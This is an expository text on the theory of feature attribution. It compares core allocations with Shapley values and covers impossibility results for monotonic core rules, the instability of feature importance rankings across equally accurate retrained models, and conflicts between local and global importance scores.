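In the model x₁ × max(x₂, x₃), explained at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the feature sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. For an attribution to be in the core, features 1 and 2 must together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for feature 3. The same holds for features 1 and 3, which leaves nothing for feature 2. The only attribution in the core is therefore (1, 0, 0). The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which gives features 1 and 2 a total of only 5/6.

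By Young's uniqueness theorem, a symmetric and locally accurate rule that gives (1, 0, 0) here can't be consistent. Giving up symmetry doesn't help with more than three players. Young showed that in games with five or more players, no rule that always selects from the core when it isn't empty can be monotonic. Monotonic here has Young's weaker sense, that a player doesn't receive less when only sets containing that player rise in value. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998), by Dan Housman and Lori Clark, extends the result to four players and shows that infinitely many monotonic core rules exist for three.

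A game from Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, gives a short proof for four players:

1. Let the pairs {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4} and all groups of three be worth 12. All four players together are worth 24, and every other set is worth 0. The core contains (6, 6, 6, 6), among other allocations.
2. Raise the value of {2,3,4} to 24. Player 1 must now receive 0, so players 3 and 4 need at least 12 each, and the only core allocation is (0, 0, 12, 12). The only set that changed contains player 2, so player 2 can't have received more than 0 in the original game.
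3. Raise {1,3,4} instead. The core is again (0, 0, 12, 12), so player 1 can't have received more than 0 originally.
4. Raising {1,2,4} or {1,2,3} gives the core allocation (12, 12, 0, 0), which imposes the same limit on players 4 and 3.
5. All four players must therefore receive at most 0 in the original game, but they have 24 to divide.

The conflict does not arise for some models. Arin notes that the Shapley value always lies in the core of a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the group grows. Models whose features only reinforce each other, such as x₁x₂, produce convex games.

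The core is hard to justify as a requirement for explanations in general, because features can't leave a model to earn more elsewhere, as players in a game can. Many models also have an empty core. In an OR model with two features, each feature alone gives 1, so each must receive at least 1, but the total is only 1. Whether the core is empty can also depend on how we express the output. If x₁x₂ is the probability that a lender approves a loan, every non-negative split of the total is in the core. If we instead explain the probability of rejection, 1 − x₁x₂, each feature alone changes nothing and the two together change the output by −1. Each feature must then receive at least 0, but the attributions must add up to −1, so the core is empty.

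Li and colleagues also tested the egalitarian least core, which exists for every model. It keeps the total correct, minimises the largest shortfall of any group, and breaks ties by minimising the sum of squared attributions. It gives each feature ½ for the OR model and gives (1, 0, 0) for the three-feature model above. It is symmetric and locally accurate but differs from the Shapley value, so it isn't consistent. It had the best ranking score on two of the 12 datasets.

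### One ranking for equally good models

Training the same kind of model again on the same data, with a different random seed, can produce a model that is just as accurate but relies on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, examine what this does to rankings of features by their importance over a whole dataset. They define three requirements:

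- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher importance score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness that is another name for local accuracy.

Suppose one model gives income a higher score than debt, and an equally good model gives debt the higher score. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If the ranking is stable, it applies to both models, so it is unfaithful to the one that scores the features in the opposite order. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

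The proof is almost immediate once two models disagree, so what matters is how often they do. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two features with identical roles in the data, they derive a 50% chance that retraining reverses the order. In simulations with groups of correlated features, the reversal rate for single models was 16% to 19%. Their formula for how unevenly boosted trees use two correlated features also overstates the problem. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the trees split on one feature 5.3 times as often as on the other, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5.

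One proposed solution is to train several models, average the importance scores, and accept ties. If two features play the same role in the data, their average scores converge. Averages over a finite number of models rarely match exactly, so the procedure treats two features as tied when their averages differ by little compared with the standard error of the difference. In the simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals to between 3% and 4%. One pair of features in a breast cancer dataset needed more models, with reversals in 29.8% of comparisons at 25 models and none at 50.

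None of this conflicts with local accuracy or consistency, which exact Shapley values satisfy for each model separately. (Caraker and colleagues wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved local accuracy and linearity can't coexist. Shapley values have both.) But if we average the signed Shapley values of 25 models for one prediction, linearity makes the result the Shapley values of the models' average output. They add up correctly for that average, not for the one model a lender uses. An applicant asking why that model rejected her needs that model's attributions, while the average is more useful to a scientist asking which features matter for the outcome.

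### Agreement between local and global scores

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) proves that the axioms behind Marginal Contribution Importance (MCI), a score that gives each feature its largest marginal contribution in any context, conflict with two conditions relating global scores (over a dataset) to local ones (for individual cases). The first is that the global value of each set of features must be the average of its local values. The second, which people often expect to hold, is that the global importance of each feature must be the average of its local importances.

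A dataset with two cases is enough to show the conflict. In the first, the value function v behaves like an OR model, so each feature adds 1 alone and 0 after the other feature. In the second, v behaves like an AND model, so each feature adds 0 alone and 1 after the other feature. Each feature's largest contribution is 1 in both cases, so its average importance is 1. But in the averaged value function, each feature adds 0.5 whether it is alone or comes after the other, so its global importance is 0.5.

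MCI is consistent, because the largest of several numbers can't fall when none of them falls, but it isn't locally accurate. The Shapley value avoids the conflict because it is linear. It gives each feature 0.5 in both cases and for their average. This agreement holds for signed values, but the usual global SHAP score averages absolute values so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel out, and it generally differs from the Shapley value of the averaged function.

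Another result in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* does concern SHAP. It requires each feature to have the same importance for the model as for the data when the model predicts the outcome perfectly. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches. Both features are equally informative, but a perfect model may use only one. Interventional Shapley values then give the unused feature zero, as with the two equal features earlier, so they can't match the equal scores for the data, while conditional Shapley values can.
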